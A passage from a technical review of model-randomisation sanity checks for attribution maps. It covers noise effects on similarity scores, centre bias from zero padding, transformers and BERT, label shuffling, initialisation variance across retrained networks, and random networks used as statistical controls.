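Noise can also hide a method's insensitivity to the weights. Suppose a method returns the same picture of the input whatever the weights are, and adds fresh noise each time. If the picture has variance 1 and the noise has variance $\nu$, the correlation between two of its maps is $1/(1+\nu)$. With no noise, the correlation is 1 and the method fails the test. With $\nu = 9$, it is 0.1 and the method passes, although the picture still does not depend on the weights.

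Changing the measure doesn't help, because Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and the mean squared difference between maps. When maps are scaled so that their average squared score is 1, the mean squared difference between two unrelated maps with means near zero is 2. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value in the cascade, which suggests that their good results are partly due to the noise of shattered gradients.

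Even so, a noisy gradient differs from a random number generator. Computing the gradient twice with the same weights and the same image gives identical maps, whereas the generator would give two unrelated ones. So when the gradient map changes in a randomisation test, the new weights caused the change. The theorem shows that a big change is no evidence of a good explanation, but it does not show that the gradient is insensitive to the weights.

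Some maps have the opposite problem and look more alike than they should. In *qZACH-ViT*, the model's own explanation maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after full randomisation, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, and chance would give 0.10. The cosine stays high even if the peaks have moved because these maps are smooth and have no negative scores.

Binder and colleagues conclude that similarity scores can show whether randomisation affects a map, but can't rank the methods. In the published version, they extend the warning to every test and advise researchers to combine several. They do not dispute that changing the weights should change the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had called their own longer paper a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

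Researchers have only partly followed this advice. Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticism and call the test a "complementary diagnostic tool", but they still take low similarity scores for some of their own methods as a sign of exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights. *Playing the Network Backward* replaces SSIM with the Spearman correlation because of Binder and colleagues' work, but the Spearman correlation also gives noisy maps better scores. There is no agreed alternative. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

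### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the test. Their **smooth** version removes noise before it compares the maps. As in SmoothGrad, it averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image, once for the original network and once for the randomised one, and then computes the SSIM between the two averages. The results stopped changing much at about $N = 50$.

They applied it to seven explanation methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with 1,000 ImageNet images. As Binder and colleagues' theory predicts, the similarity scores of the gradient methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging over 50 copies removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the difference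 between the best and worst methods.

The smooth test also changes what it measures. Averaging gradient maps produces a SmoothGrad map, so the test no longer evaluates the plain gradient that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may be a genuine property of a method and that removing it could bias the result.

Their **efficient** version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

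$$\xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network to a fully randomised one:

$$q = \frac{\xi(E_{\text{random}}) - \xi(E_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}$$

For example, with four bins, a trained network's map might have 70 per cent of its pixels in one bin and 10 per cent in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's map fills all four bins equally, its entropy is 1.39 and $q$ is 0.47. The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Pure noise has about the same histogram each time, so its $q$ is close to zero and it no longer gets the best score.

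Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods this way on the two ImageNet networks and on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was best throughout. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Random scores usually ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins.

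This test can't measure whether trained and random networks give similar maps, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. Both maps could outline the same bird in the same place, and the method would still do well if the random network's scores were spread more evenly. If the same scores were rearranged so that every pixel's score moved, $q$ would be zero.

Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a slight disturbance of the image or the weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods, the efficient test was the most reliable in nine, the smooth test in seven and the original test in none. But the averages were close, at 0.65 for the efficient test, 0.62 for the smooth test and 0.61 for the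 original, so the revisions improved reliability only modestly.

### How much similarity is too much

Binder and colleagues give good reasons to expect some similarity but don't quantify it, so we can't tell whether an SSIM of 0.5 after several random layers is appropriate or far too high. Their occlusion experiments used only trained networks. Running the same test on the partly random network would help. If its map correctly identified the patches that most affected the network's output, the map's resemblance to the original would be justified.

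For some methods, the maps are clearly more similar than these arguments can justify. The LRP-α1β0 maps for a cat and a dog class were almost identical even in a fully trained VGG-16, where preserved activations cannot explain the similarity. If the two logits depend on different parts of the photograph, at least one of the maps is wrong.

To find where the influence of the weights gets lost, *Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the pixels and measures how far the path probabilities shift when the weights change. These probabilities differed sharply from the original ones as soon as the cascade began, and the distance levelled off near the value for two unrelated random networks. The maps still kept some of their structure. Across images, the change in the paths was almost unrelated to the change in the map, with absolute correlations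 of at most 0.19. The new weights alter the calculation, but much of the difference disappears when the method adds up all the paths that end at the same pixel. According to the paper, this does not make such a map suitable for debugging a model.

### Randomising the lower layers first

All three arguments for similarity assume that some layers below the random ones are still trained. They support the lower-layer premise for methods such as gradient times input, which the rank-1 theorem for the z⁺ rule does not cover. They give no reason to expect random lower layers to do the same job as trained ones. Binder and colleagues suggest starting the randomisation at the input, because this would remove the strong activations that Theorem 2 depends on.

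Hedström and colleagues ran the cascading randomisation in both directions on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first step either way, but the maps changed faster when the randomisation began at the input, and the methods differed less from one another. Even guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights in the usual order, starting at the output, now responded to them.

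This counts against the architecture premise, because the convolutions, pooling and depth were the same in both directions. A fair objection for the gradient is that random filters may detect much the same edges as trained ones but output them in different channels, which would disrupt the trained layers above. The objection is less convincing for the z⁺ rule, because the upper layers influence its maps so little that most of the change must come from the lower layers.

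Full randomisation leaves no trained layer that responds weakly to the lake or strongly to the fish. Skip connections still carry a signal past each block, but random filters now produce it. The similarity that remains in LRP-ε maps must therefore have another source, most likely the input image.

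## Convolutional networks compared with other architectures

If the architecture makes the attribution maps of trained and random networks similar, the degree of similarity should vary between architectures. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (ICML 2026) reports that the maps of convolutional networks favour the centre of the image, even when the network is untrained and the input is random. Vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons largely lack this bias, which the paper traces to design choices such as zero padding and the growth of the receptive field.

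Zero padding adds a border of zeros around each feature map so that a filter can be centred on the outermost positions and the map keeps its size. The receptive field of a unit, the patch of the image that can affect it, grows with every layer. According to the paper, the centre bias helps explain why trained and random networks give similar maps. Two maps that are both brightest in the middle look somewhat alike, even if they have nothing else in common.

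### Counting paths to the output

A pixel can influence the output only along paths through the network, and pixels near the border have fewer paths. In a row of five pixels followed by a zero-padded layer with a filter three pixels wide, the middle pixel feeds three units, but an end pixel feeds only two, because the third would lie outside the row. The counts across the row are 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. With a second such layer, a pixel's count is the sum of the counts of the units it feeds. An end pixel has 2 + 3 = 5 paths, its neighbour has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and the middle pixel has 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. With more layers, the ratio of an end pixel's count to the middle pixel's falls towards one half.

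In a two-dimensional image, the counts for rows and columns multiply. After two layers, a corner pixel of a 5 × 5 image has 25 paths and the central pixel has 81.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, counted the paths in real networks by setting every weight to 1. They call the result a foveation map, after the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The kind of padding makes a large difference, as the row of five pixels shows:

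| Padding | Paths after one layer | Paths after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| Zeros | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 |
| Reflection (copies the end pixel's neighbour) | 2, 4, 3, 4, 2 | 6, 11, 11, 11, 6 |
| Symmetric (copies the end pixel) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Circular (continues from the other end) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |

Without padding, the advantage of central pixels grows exponentially with the number of layers, according to *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* (2021). Zero padding greatly reduces this advantage but does not remove it. In the maps that Alsallakh and colleagues made for VGG-19 with 512 × 512-pixel images, zero padding lowered the path counts only towards the edges. Path counting therefore predicts a broad bright area with a darker margin rather than a sharp peak in the middle.

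The width of this margin depends on the receptive field, since a unit loses paths only if its field extends past the edge of the image. More layers therefore widen the margin. ResNet-101 has twice as many convolutional layers with filters wider than one pixel as ResNet-50, and its margin is twice as wide. Pooling also widens the margin. The last three convolutional layers of VGG-16 work on a grid of 14 × 14 cells, where their padding affects the outer three cells on each side, which correspond to 48 of the image's 224 pixels.

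### From path counts to gradients

A real random network has weights of both signs, so the contributions of different paths partly cancel. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) derives what remains. If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance $C$, the average gradient at every pixel is zero. For a row of pixels, its variance follows the rule

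$$\text{Var}\big[g_i^{(l-1)}\big] = C \sum_{a} \text{Var}\big[g_{i+a}^{(l)}\big]$$

where $g_i^{(l)}$ is the gradient at position $i$ of layer $l$ and the sum covers the positions that $i$ feeds. Apart from the factor $C$, this is the rule for counting paths. The variance is therefore proportional to the number of paths, and the typical size of the gradient to its square root. In the 5 × 5 example, a corner pixel's gradient is typically 5/9 as large as the central pixel's. The derivation assumes that the gradients are independent of the weights, which holds for linear networks but generally not for networks with ReLUs.

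Path counting also explains why the other two architectures lack the bias. In a multilayer perceptron, every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, so all pixels have the same number of paths. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In its attention layers, every token receives input from every other token, so no patch has more paths than another, however deep the network is.

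### A prior over position, not over edges

The centre bias supports the architecture premise, but not in the form Adebayo and colleagues proposed. They expected the architecture to favour low-level features such as edges, whereas padding favours certain positions regardless of what the image shows there. The bias also doesn't depend especially on the lower layers, because padding acts in every convolutional layer, and the margin it affects is widest in the upper ones, where each cell covers more of the image.

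The bias is the same for every photograph, so a random network's map of one photograph should share it with a trained network's map of a different photograph. Comparing those maps controls for the bias, and any further similarity between the two networks' maps of the same photograph must have another cause. The earlier test on chest X-rays used a similar control, because its threshold was the average similarity between maps of different X-rays.

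If pixels near the border really do have less influence on the output, a faithful map should be centred. Alsallakh and colleagues found that a traffic light detector gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7 per cent when the light lay in a band affected by padding, but a high score when they shifted the image up or down. After they switched to symmetric padding and retrained the detector, its average precision rose from 49.6 to 57 per cent.

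The bias probably contributes little to the pixel-by-pixel similarity of gradient maps. VGG-16 has zero padding, yet its trained and random gradient maps were almost uncorrelated in *Playing the Network Backward*, probably because pixel-to-pixel noise hides the gradual change in typical gradient size. In the 5 × 5 example, the central pixel has more than three times as many paths as a corner. But if the gradients otherwise behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the correlation between the log gradient sizes in two maps is only about 0.025. Someone looking at a small or blurred map averages over many pixels and could notice the bright centre much more easily.

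The centre bias could also be mistaken for an ability to find objects. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* reports that a randomly initialised convolutional network can locate objects surprisingly well, and attributes this to a built-in tendency to focus on them. But many photographs show the object in the middle, so a method that always picks the centre, like the baseline in Zhang and colleagues' pointing test, often locates it too.

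*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* separates the two explanations by moving the object in a corner-shift benchmark, and uses a Center-Shift Index to measure how the scores in the map redistribute. Training partly shifts the maps towards the object, but the architecture still dominates the maps of random networks. This is evidence against a built-in preference for objects, at least in attribution maps.

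### Centre bias from training

Trained networks can also favour the centre for reasons unrelated to the number of paths. Zero padding marks the border, and a network can learn to use it to locate things. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that a VGG network trained without padding did much worse at picking out the most conspicuous objects in an image than one trained with it. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zero padding supplies more position information than reflection, replication or circular padding.

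A larger receptive field helps a network use this information. In an experiment for *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017), padded convolutional networks learned to draw a square in the middle of the output, as far as possible from the borders, although the input gave no clue to its position. Among networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with larger receptive fields drew the square more accurately. None of the networks learned the task when the images were randomly cropped during training.

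The training images can also cause a position bias. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) compares U-nets, a type of convolutional network, trained on objects in different places. The saliency maps of networks trained on objects in the middle changed greatly when objects appeared at the edges. The maps of networks trained on objects at the edges did not change this much.

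Transformers can also acquire a centre bias in training. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that CLIP models, which match images with text, focus disproportionately on the middle of the image. Many of these models are vision transformers. A centred map from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the architecture itself favours the centre, even if a random network's map is also centred.

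### Grid patterns and object detectors

Downsampling can leave another pattern in the maps that depends only on position. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a padded row of seven, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once, giving path counts of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, these counts would form a checkerboard. Alsallakh and colleagues found such checkerboards in the path counts of ResNets, but not in those of VGG-19, whose pooling windows don't overlap. The grid-like texture in Nie and colleagues' maps of a random ResNet-50 may therefore come from downsampling rather than from the skip connections.

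With six pixels instead of seven, the counts are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, because the filter never reaches the padding on the right. ResNets have this problem with the usual 224 × 224 pixel images. Pixels on the right and at the bottom have fewer paths, so the bias should be slightly off-centre.

A checkerboard also appeared when Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised three networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. They made maps for 15 detections with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, both with and without SmoothGrad. They then scored how much the maps depended on the weights, using six visual criteria such as whether the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector. SmoothGrad made no difference to the scores, of which 7 was the highest possible:

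| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. All three detectors are convolutional, so the differences must come from other features of the architecture. Because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove and is the same as the plain gradient. The method's map of the random network was noise, as the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts for the gradient.

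In Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random. The pattern raised the structural similarity (SSIM) between the random and trained maps, even though it had shifted across the image. The architecture therefore made these maps more alike through an artefact, not through anything in the photograph.

SSD512 comes closest to the original conjecture, because the explanations from all four methods resembled an edge detector's output when the network's weights were random. However, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients can both reproduce the input's edges for reasons specific to those methods, and the plain gradient was not tested. The scores also rest on visual judgement of a small sample. Padmanabhan and colleagues are inconsistent about Faster R-CNN, saying in some places that it fails the test and in others that all the explanation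 methods passed.

### Vision transformers

The results for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, do not suggest that convolution is necessary for the similarity. If it were, randomisation should change this network's maps more than those of convolutional networks. *Playing the Network Backward* reports an unsigned rank correlation of 0.454 and a HOG similarity of 0.469 between maps from the trained and fully randomised ViT-B/16 under LRP with α = 2 and β = 1. No other method had a higher rank correlation on this network, and none reached 0.454 on VGG-16, a convolutional network.

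But the "full" randomisation again left part of the network trained: the layer normalisation, the position information, and the weights that compute the attention's queries, keys and values. These attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others and what it receives from them, make up about a quarter of the weights in each block. The propagation rule may also have contributed, since it multiplies by the input at the lowest layer, and Sixt and colleagues found that its explanations of convolutional networks depend little on the upper layers.

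Randomising the attention weights can change a map greatly. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), a cascade randomised only the linear layers in the attention modules of DeiT-small, a smaller vision transformer. This destroyed the maps, which the paper's method builds from the network's attention. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a cascade also visibly changed the maps that another method, Grad-ECLIP, made for ViT-B/16. Both results rest on example pictures without similarity scores, so we can't compare them directly with the correlation of 0.454.

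*qZACH-ViT* reports mixed results for a small medical transformer. Of the methods tested, integrated gradients changed most under full randomisation, but its maps before and after still had a cosine similarity of 0.628. That similarity may be due to chance, because two unrelated maps would have a cosine similarity of 2/π, or about 0.64, if they contained absolute values of scores drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The model's own maps had a much higher cosine similarity, but the rank correlation between their patches was negative.

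### A transformer that keeps patches apart

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, designed a transformer whose explanation is part of its calculation. In an ordinary vision transformer, attention mixes the information from all the patches. In theirs, the Hindered Transformer (HiT), patches can't exchange information through attention. Only a separate class token collects information from them, and this token ends up as a sum of contributions from the individual patches:

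$$t_{\text{class}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{i} v_{l,i}$$

Here $v_{l,i}$ is the contribution of patch $i$ in layer $l$, including an equal share of the constant terms. Because the final classifier is linear, applying it to each contribution separately gives a map whose scores add up to the class logit. This transparency reduces accuracy. The larger HiT classifies 75.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 83.6 per cent for a similar ordinary transformer.

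Jeanneret and colleagues randomised the model's layers in a cascade and measured the rank and Pearson correlations between the resulting maps and the originals. Both fell below 0.5 when they randomised the classifier, then levelled off as they randomised further layers. They take the low correlations as evidence that the maps show what the model uses.

The plateau suggests that some of the remaining similarity doesn't come from the weights. Most of HiT's patches never interact, except where pooling averages neighbouring ones, so convolution and padding can't be the cause. The content of the patches is a more likely source, since a patch with strong contrast could produce a large contribution under many different sets of weights, much as a bright pixel does in gradient times input. The position information that transformers add to each patch could also add to the similarity.

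Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, found that pretraining made explanations depend more on the learned weights. They studied nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Both transformers were pretrained, but seven of the convolutional networks were not, so a difference between the two groups could come from pretraining instead of architecture.

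### The same test on text

BERT is also a transformer, and in tests by Kokhlikyan and colleagues its maps became dissimilar to the originals as soon as the first layer in the cascade was randomised. The median cosine similarity between the two sets of maps was close to zero.

Low similarity can mean that the maps are noisy, as Binder and colleagues warned. Kokhlikyan and colleagues provide some evidence against this for BERT. They measured max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. For integrated gradients on BERT, max-sensitivity was 0.33 before randomisation and 0.28 when the cascade reached the lowest encoder layer. On the image network Inception, it rose from 0.29 to as much as 0.45.

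They also measured infidelity, the error when an explanation is used to predict how a change in the input will affect the output. For Inception, it rose from 2.8 to 12.7 million during the cascade, while for BERT it stayed below 10⁻¹⁵. Infidelity depends heavily on the scale of the output, so these figures are weak evidence of which network has better explanations. But together with the stable max-sensitivity, they suggest that BERT's maps changed because its weights did, not because randomisation made its gradients erratic.

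The contrast between BERT and ViT-B/16 is hard to explain by architecture, since both are transformers. But the experiments also differ in their inputs, their explanation methods and how much of each network they randomised. To isolate the effect of the input, an experimenter would need to apply the same explanation method to both networks, randomise all their weights and compare the maps with the same measure.

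## What training adds to the map

A trained network's attribution map depends on the image, the architecture, the random starting weights and what the network learned from its data. Comparing it with a random network's map shows only the combined effect of training. Other experiments still train the network but vary one factor, such as the labels, the starting weights or the order of the examples. This makes it easier to tell how much of the map comes from what the network learned.

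### Networks trained on shuffled labels

In the longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that randomised labels instead of weights. They shuffled the training labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7. They then trained their convolutional network and their perceptron until each gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Because no rule connects such labels to the images, the networks had to memorise them one by one, and they did no better than guessing on test images.

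The researchers then explained the same test images with these networks and with networks trained on the correct labels:

| Method | Change in the map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | substantial |
| Grad-CAM | highlighted area became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | visible, but most of the digit still got positive scores |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | many signs changed, but the shape of the input stayed clear |

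A network trained on shuffled labels differs from a random one because training has adjusted all of its layers. The lower layers have adapted to the images, and the upper layers turn their output into the memorised labels. The network lacks only a real link between what an image shows and its label. If a map stays the same without this link, it can't explain how the network recognises a digit.

This test of the conjecture is less specific than a cascade because shuffling the labels can affect every layer, so a changed map could be due to the lower layers, the upper layers or both. An unchanged map would fit the lower-layer premise, provided that both networks had learned similar low-level features, but it would also fit the input explanation. For integrated gradients, the input is the more likely cause. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test with and without the factor that multiplies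 the averaged gradient by the input, and found that the maps kept the structure of the image with the factor but looked random without it.

According to the abstract of the longer paper, some methods are independent of both the training data and the weights. The guided backpropagation results don't support this, because its maps did change. The objection was that they still looked plausible. The bug in the 2018 code is unlikely to affect this test, which doesn't replace any weights.

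A bigger problem is the lack of a control. Adebayo and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels, but not with a second network trained on correct labels from different starting weights. If the gradient maps of the two correctly labelled networks would also have differed, part of the change that the paper measured was not due to the labels.

### Thirty networks trained on the same images

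Later work suggests that they would have disagreed a great deal. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, starting each from different random weights. The networks were about equally good, with validation accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each image, the researchers averaged the 30 maps to get a mean map μ and computed the standard deviation σ at every pixel. They then divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

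$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

In this signal-to-noise ratio, the signal is what the networks have in common and the noise is what varies between them. The ratio averaged 0.589 for the gradient, so the noise was 70 per cent larger than the signal.

The ratio also gives a rough idea of how alike the maps of any two networks are. If each map is μ plus independent noise, the expected cosine similarity between two of them is about

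$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2}$$

For a ratio of 0.589, this is 0.26. So two networks with the same architecture and training images, and nearly the same accuracy, give quite different gradient maps of the same photograph. If the architecture determined the map, all 30 networks would give nearly the same one, and the noise would be close to zero.

One reservation is that the ratio uses signed gradients. Two networks that highlighted the same pixels with opposite signs would count as disagreeing completely, although their heat maps of absolute values would look identical. But the networks also differed in where they placed the highlights. For a photograph of a golf ball, the highlighted area in one network's map had almost no overlap with the average map. (Woerl and colleagues picked their example maps for their variability, so this is an extreme case.)

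The signal can't come from the architecture alone, at least for the plain gradient. In an untrained network, reversing the sign of every output weight gives another network that is just as likely, and its gradient map is the negative of the first. The signed maps of many untrained networks therefore average to zero everywhere. With only 30 networks, the maps would not cancel perfectly, and the ratio would be about 1/√30, or 0.18. The ratio of 0.589 is well above this, so training must have given the networks something in common. The architecture may still affect the unsigned pattern of each map, which this argument does not cover.

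### Starting weights and the order of the examples

The networks differed in their starting weights and in the random order in which they saw the training images. To separate these effects, Woerl and colleagues trained another set of ResNet-18s with identical starting weights. The ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 for networks with different starting weights in the same experiment. By the formula above, the similarity between two maps rises only from 0.33 to 0.41. Most of the disagreement therefore remains when the networks have the same architecture, images and starting weights.

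Changing the training procedure didn't remove the noise either. The main experiment used a fast training schedule, and a slower, more conventional one gave a ratio of 0.79.

On Fashion-MNIST, the researchers trained 20 networks of each design, varying the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128. More filters raised the ratio, more layers lowered it, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply. Linear networks with one or two layers produced the most stable maps. Their training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Architecture evidently influences how much the maps vary between training runs, even though it doesn't determine what they show.

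*Agree to Disagree* (2021) likewise reports that deep networks with identical architectures gave distinct explanations when the random seed, data order or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) changed. In contrast, support vector machines, an older type of classifier with a convex training problem, gave very consistent explanations.

Starting weights can matter more when there is very little data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select the most important features in a tiny dataset on heat stress in corals, and compared the selections using an index that is 0 for random selection and 1 for identical choices. Networks with different starting weights but the same training samples scored between 0.00 and 0.06. Networks with the same starting weights but different samples scored between 0.13 and 0.30, so the gradients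 reflected the starting weights more than the data. The study describes this as consistent with earlier findings that gradients can reflect architecture and initialisation. Its results support only the part about initialisation, because the networks with different starting weights also shared an architecture and their agreement was close to zero.

### Other explanation methods

Woerl and colleagues repeated their measurements with more elaborate methods. These are the ratios on Imagenette:

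| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.589 | 0.585 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to integrated gradients) | 0.681 | 0.724 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.978 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.418 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.919 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 0.748 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 1.370 | 3.171 |

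Only Grad-CAM reached a ratio above 1. Its maps are coarse, so each cell averages over a large patch of the image, which removes fine noise. Its final ReLU may help too, because scores that are never negative can't cancel in the average. If every score were an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with negative draws set to zero, the ratio would be 0.68 even though the networks had nothing in common. The last-layer ratios are well above that, so the networks' maps highlight some of the same regions.

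Integrated gradients uses the same image factor for all 30 networks, but its ratio is only slightly higher than the gradient's, as we would expect from a signed measure.

Maps can be faithful even when the ratio is low, because two networks can recognise a dog by different features, such as the ears and the fur, and their maps should then differ. Woerl and colleagues believe that this explains part of the variation and that background noise explains the rest. They suggest that SHAP may score worst because it picks out the features that a particular network uses. Whether the variation is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone debugging one network wants to see its peculiarities, while someone studying which features of a tumour predict its growth wants only the features that all good networks would find.

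For the second purpose, the remedy is to average the maps of many networks. The noise falls with the square root of their number, so averaging 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5 times, which would take the gradient's ratio on ResNet-18 from 0.589 to about 3.2. The averaged gradient map is also the exact gradient of the networks' average logit, so it explains the 30 networks as a group but not necessarily any one of them.

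### Random networks as a statistical control

Researchers often use random networks to test whether an explanation method passes or fails. A random network can also serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes such a test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

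To carry out the proposed test, a researcher chooses a number $T$ that measures how strongly an explanation supports some claim, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then randomises the network $B$ times, applies the same explanation method each time and computes $T$ again. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the second term in the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random networks are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

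Suppose the claim is that a classifier has learned to rely on the bird in a photograph, and $T$ is the share of positive scores that fall inside the bird's outline. If the trained network's share is 0.7 and none of 20 random networks reaches it, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of them reach it, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19, and the map is poor evidence for the claim. Because all the maps use the same photograph and architecture, the random networks' maps have the same bias towards the centre as the trained network's map, and the same outlines wherever the method copies them from the input.

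A method that returns pure noise gets an excellent score when we measure the similarity between trained and random maps. It would usually fail this test in the bird example, because its noise would fall inside the outline about as often for the random networks as for the trained one.

Choosing $T$ for attribution maps is harder than it looks from the formula. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions one candidate, the correlation between a map's scores and the real effects of changing the input. But a perfect method would predict these effects correctly for a random network too, so every random network would tie with the trained one and the p-value would be 1. The test is therefore better suited to claims about what a network has learned than to claims about whether an explanation method is faithful.

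The control can also be a network with only one block randomised, which shows whether the effect depends on that block, or a network trained on shuffled labels, which shows whether it depends on the correct labels. Outside attribution, the paper reports that simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of the language model BERT much better than chance, but not significantly better than from randomly reinitialised copies. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features.

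### A complete set of comparisons for a weather model

A single similarity score between a trained and a random network is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem for a weather model by making four comparisons instead of one. The model is a graph neural network that predicts the weather from two earlier states of the atmosphere, passing information along the links between points on a global grid. An attribution map scores every input variable at every grid point for its effect on one predicted value, such as the temperature at one place.

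They randomised all the weights at once, with five different seeds, and compared the following:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trained map with random map | similarity that remains without the learned weights |
| Random map with random map from another seed | similarity due to the input and the architecture alone |
| Trained map with the input | how far the trained map copies the input |
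| Random map with the input | how far an untrained map copies the input |

The comparison with the input matters because some methods produce maps that take their structure from it. *Playing the Network Backward* reports this for LIME on both VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson correlation to measure how similar the maps were. They avoided Spearman correlation because each prediction depends mainly on a limited region, so most scores are almost zero and would inflate it, as the black background does in MNIST. They also ranked the input variables by their total share of the scores and compared these rankings separately.

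For two forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the integrated gradients maps from trained networks always correlated less with the maps from random networks than the random networks' maps did with one another. The same was true of the variable rankings. Spatial correlation with the input was almost zero for both trained and random networks. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients.

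In this model, the random networks' maps share a pattern that the trained network's map largely lacks, and that pattern isn't a copy of the input. Its likely source is the architecture. The links between grid points limit where a prediction can get its information, and a skip connection copies the target's own previous value straight to the output. Randomisation can't change that copy, which probably makes all the random maps peak at the same point. This supports the idea that an architecture can shape the maps of untrained networks. But because the trained map departs from the shared pattern, the architecture does not determine what the map looks like after training.

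The design includes only one trained network. The results for the 30 ResNets suggest that a second one, trained from different starting weights, might have given a noticeably different map. Comparing two trained networks would show how much of the difference from the random maps is a stable result of learning from the data and how much varies between training runs.

Lucatelli and colleagues checked that the trained maps contain useful information. The rankings of the variables partly resembled a ranking by the size of the input values, so integrated gradients might simply have favoured large inputs. To test this, they removed each of the 166 input fields in turn (a field is one variable at one time) and recorded how much the prediction changed. The attribution scores predicted these changes better than the size of the inputs did.

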